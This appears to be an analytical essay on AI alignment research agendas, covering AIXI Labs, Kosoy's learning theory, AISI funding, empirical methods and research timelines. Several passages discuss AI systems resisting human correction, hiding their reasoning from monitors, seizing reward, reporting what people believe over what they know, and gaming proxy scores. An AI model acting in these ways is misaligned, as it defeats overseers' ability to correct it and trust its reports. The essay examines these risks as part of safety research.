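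A problem that the ideal agent lacks can still cause a disaster, because every real system is bounded. Suppose a problem that better reasoning will gradually fix has a 10% chance of causing a disaster this year, and the chance halves every year after that. The total risk is about 19%. A problem that no improvement fixes, but has only a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, would take about 21 years to reach the same total risk.

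Inner misalignment is a harder case for the rule. An ideal agent avoids it only by definition, which doesn't help developers who train a neural network, however much computing power they have. It therefore belongs on the list of hard problems.

### What different programmes bet on

Most alignment research either studies current systems or develops theories about idealised agents, according to *My research agenda and work*. Several programmes now try to connect the two but disagree about where to start.

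AIXI Labs, a London non-profit with a core team of Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar, starts from the ideal agent. It argues in its July 2026 announcement that textbook theories of reinforcement learning miss the central problem because their assumptions rule out irreversible mistakes. Wyeth provisionally takes what he calls the "modest stance", that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

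AIXI Labs has two main aims. The first is to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could be catastrophic. This would help most if alignment is so hard that ordinary research would eventually justify a pause anyway, because a stronger case could bring the pause forward. The second is to adapt safer variants of AIXI to agents built on language models, which AIXI Labs thinks could succeed only if alignment is easy and superintelligence takes slightly longer to arrive. Some commenters worry that the work could make AI more dangerous by making it more like AIXI. The team replies that, if anything, it will argue against training language models to be more like AIXI.

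*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes one variant of this kind. The agent can't rule out that an event it has never seen will bring the lowest possible reward, −*L*, forever. It hands control to a mentor whenever its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. For simplicity, suppose value means average reward per step, the usual reward is 1, and every plan in some unfamiliar situation has a 1% chance of bringing −*L* forever. If *L* is 1,000, the best plan is worth 0.99 − 10 ≈ −9, so the mentor takes over. If *L* is 100, the best plan is worth −0.01, so the agent goes ahead.

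The paper proves that the agent needs the mentor for safety only a limited number of times. The agent also spends some steps learning from mentors, but the bound on the share of these steps falls nearly sevenfold between a million steps and a billion. The guarantees depend partly on how much weight the prior gives to the true environment, so the agent still needs a good prior.

The *learning-theoretic agenda* also begins with AIXI but tries to replace the parts that need unlimited resources. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, says the aim is a theory precise enough to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. One of the agenda's main topics is how a bounded agent can learn about a complicated world by learning about its parts. For example, twenty objects with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ combinations of states, far too many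 to learn about one at a time, but there are only 200 states to learn about if the agent considers each object separately.

Some of the limits she studies would affect an ideal agent too. Suppose a reward is locked behind a password of 40 binary digits. Describing the password takes only 40 bits, but even an ideal agent needs about half a trillion guesses on average to find it. So a theory of learning can't guarantee that an agent will quickly master every world that has a short description.

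Kosoy argues that researchers need to understand every fundamental aspect of intelligent agency. If they don't understand some aspect, an AI might lack it and be too weak to protect people from other AIs, or have it for reasons nobody understands and probably be misaligned. This seems too strong as a general rule, since engineers built useful steam engines before anyone had a good theory of heat. But the engineers could learn from each failure and build a better engine, which may not be possible with a superintelligence.

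*The hard core of alignment* argues that it won't be, and that this is a common obstacle behind many alignment problems that look separate. What people want is too complicated to write down, so an AI has to learn it by interacting with them. But an AI competent enough to do that could also interfere with their corrections. If it becomes that competent before it cares about what people want, they may not get another chance to correct it.

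The same essay expresses caution about Kosoy's proposed alignment method because very few people understand its assumptions well enough to question them. Kosoy has replied that she hopes to build an AI this way, but only once the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have been tested extensively. Even then, she says she would do so only if other projects were about to build a misaligned superintelligence and refused to pause, leaving her no time to wait for stronger evidence. This is a distant prospect for now. Her research group has two members and spent about $400,000 in a year. It sought money on the funding site Manifund to hire a third member but raised nothing.

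The UK AI Security Institute has spread much more money over many approaches. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, chosen from more than 800 applications, with total funding of £27 million. One grant supports Scientist AI, the system meant to predict without pursuing goals. Another supports a Stanford team testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of network the training will produce.

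AISI's *Learning Theory*, the project's agenda for that field, focuses on training. It asks why a network learns one of the many rules that fit its training data and not another, and whether developers could spot a harmful tendency early enough to change course. It calls for guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware, not for "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". But it lists some of Kosoy's ideas as possible starting points, so the two programmes overlap. AISI had planned to open another funding round in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* says a similar round is unlikely in 2026.

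Empirical work on trained models relies most directly on the assumption that methods that work on today's models will also work on their successors. It has produced useful results quickly, such as the finding that training a model to give ethical advice greatly reduced the model's own misbehaviour. Researchers can also try to read a model's internal reasoning and step in when they see a harmful plan. *The hard core of alignment* argues that this is unlikely to last, because a capable misaligned system has an incentive to make its reasoning hard to read. If developers discard each version they catch hiding something, they may end up selecting one that hides it better.

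*My research agenda and work* proposes a middle course, which is to predict what the first transformative AI will be like in enough detail to identify how its alignment might fail. The guess is that this AI will be a language model with added human-like abilities. If that is right, this approach could be more useful than a fully general theory, but it could be much less useful if the guess is wrong.

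### Does training lead towards AIXI?

AIXI Labs believes that agents trained to pursue long-term goals and keep learning will become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful. The commenter who objected that AIXI ignores what developers mean by reward finds it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that real systems trained by popular methods will approach it as they become more capable.

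The commenter also describes an experiment that could support the organisation's worry. Researchers would build a series of agents, each better than the last at helping a person whose wishes it has to infer. The worry would gain support if the final agent suddenly stopped responding to what the person was trying to tell it, as AIXI would.

So far, the evidence for convergence is mostly about prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) says there is reason to think that modern neural networks have moved closer to Solomonoff's ideal. In a comment on another essay, Wyeth says he predicted that language models would, without special training, be fairly good at predicting data generated by a universal prior, and that they apparently are. He also cites research by Peter Bloem in which training on similar artificial data made a model better at predicting text.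 Wyeth calls this evidence very loose.

Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical barrier to pushing current methods to superintelligence, but they note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They describe the gap between AIXI and practical deep learning as an open problem, and think someone may build a superintelligence before theorists close that gap.

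A system can predict almost as well as an ideal agent without wanting reward. Several of the problems that survive idealisation depend only on good prediction, so they deserve attention even if the commenter is right. For example, behaviour is still ambiguous evidence of what people want, and an AI can still learn to report what people would believe instead of what it knows. The argument that a system will seize its reward signal also assumes that training will make it want reward. *The hard core of alignment* replies that a system might instead learn some stranger goal that earns just as much reward in training, and that this would give little reason for hope. That worry is reasonable, but we can't learn from AIXI what the stranger goal would be.

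### Can anyone test the theory?

Critics also complain that idealised theories of agency make few predictions anyone can check. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand agents, which are real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he isn't yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. He compares the field to the theory of computation, much of which came before computers.

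The commenter Nate Showell compares research on ideal agents to string theory, which studies energies far beyond the reach of experiments. An anonymous commenter adds that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. The same commenter rejects the excuse that powerful agents don't exist yet, arguing that humans and language models already exist and that a theory that can't explain either is unlikely to be reliable about a superintelligence.

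Another commenter defends the field, noting that relativity and information theory owed a great deal to pure thought and that most experiments also come to nothing. The critic answers that the successful theories survived only because scientists later tested them against the world. Altair says he does want to make predictions about current systems, but after more than three years he has no theory ready to test and thinks he may need a few more years.

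The complaint is much stronger against claims about what training will produce than against proofs that a method can't work. Only evidence about real systems can settle claims about training, but we can show without an experiment that the woman's choices at the button fit three incompatible accounts of what she wants. Wyeth acknowledges that his earlier views about the limits of language models mostly led to poor predictions, and he now spends more of his time on direct safety research.

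Even a successful prediction may be only weak evidence for a theory. For example, a simple habit could also explain the results that fitted Xu and colleagues' theory of wrong world models. AIXI Labs is hiring a researcher to test whether language-model agents show the dangers its theory predicts, such as deception and power-seeking. These tests will be most informative where the theory predicts behavior that people wouldn't already expect from watching current models.

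### Time, resemblance and automated research

Research priorities depend partly on how soon very capable systems arrive and how closely they resemble ideal Bayesian agents. Suppose a theory would take ten years to develop and would then have a 30% chance of producing a method that works on any system. Suppose also that empirical methods are ready now and have a 30% chance of working on systems like today's, but only a 3% chance of working on systems close to the ideal.

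| Very capable systems arrive in | They resemble | Chance that theory helps | Chance that empirical methods help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Today's systems | 0% | 30% |
| 3 years | The ideal | 0% | 3% |
| 15 years | Today's systems | 30% | 30% |
| 15 years | The ideal | 30% | 3% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why people with similar values can choose very different research. Theory is clearly better only if there is plenty of time and the systems come close to the ideal. *The Plan*, Wentworth's proposal to resolve the basic confusions about agency before teaching an AI human values, assumed he probably had 10 to 15 years. Someone who expects three years should mostly choose empirical work, unless a partial theory would already be useful.

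If near-ideal systems arrive within three years, neither kind of research is likely to help, and a delay would help more than either. This is the strongest reason for AIXI Labs to work on the scientific case for a pause. Twelve more years would move us from the second row of the table to the fourth, which would favour the theory-based approach that Kosoy defends in Guardians of Alignment's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*.

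AI could also shorten the ten-year theory programme. Kearns and Roth (2026) report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI tools can turn a high-level sketch of an argument into a rigorous proof. If proofs took up 40% of the programme and AI made them instant, the work would still take six years. Finishing in three years would require AI to remove 70% of the time, so it would also have to help choose the definitions and assumptions.

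A computer can verify Nayebi's proof that his agent waits for human approval, but it can't verify that his definition of "approval" matches what people mean by it. If an AI suggests the definition, people have to judge it themselves or trust a system whose alignment is still in doubt.

Empirical research is easier to automate when progress can be scored. In one study, AI agents devised training methods for ten known alignment failures and could measure whether each method worked. But a score is a proxy goal, and an agent can raise it without making the model safer. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the methods on problems the agent hasn't seen, as the study did, though they still have to think of those problems.
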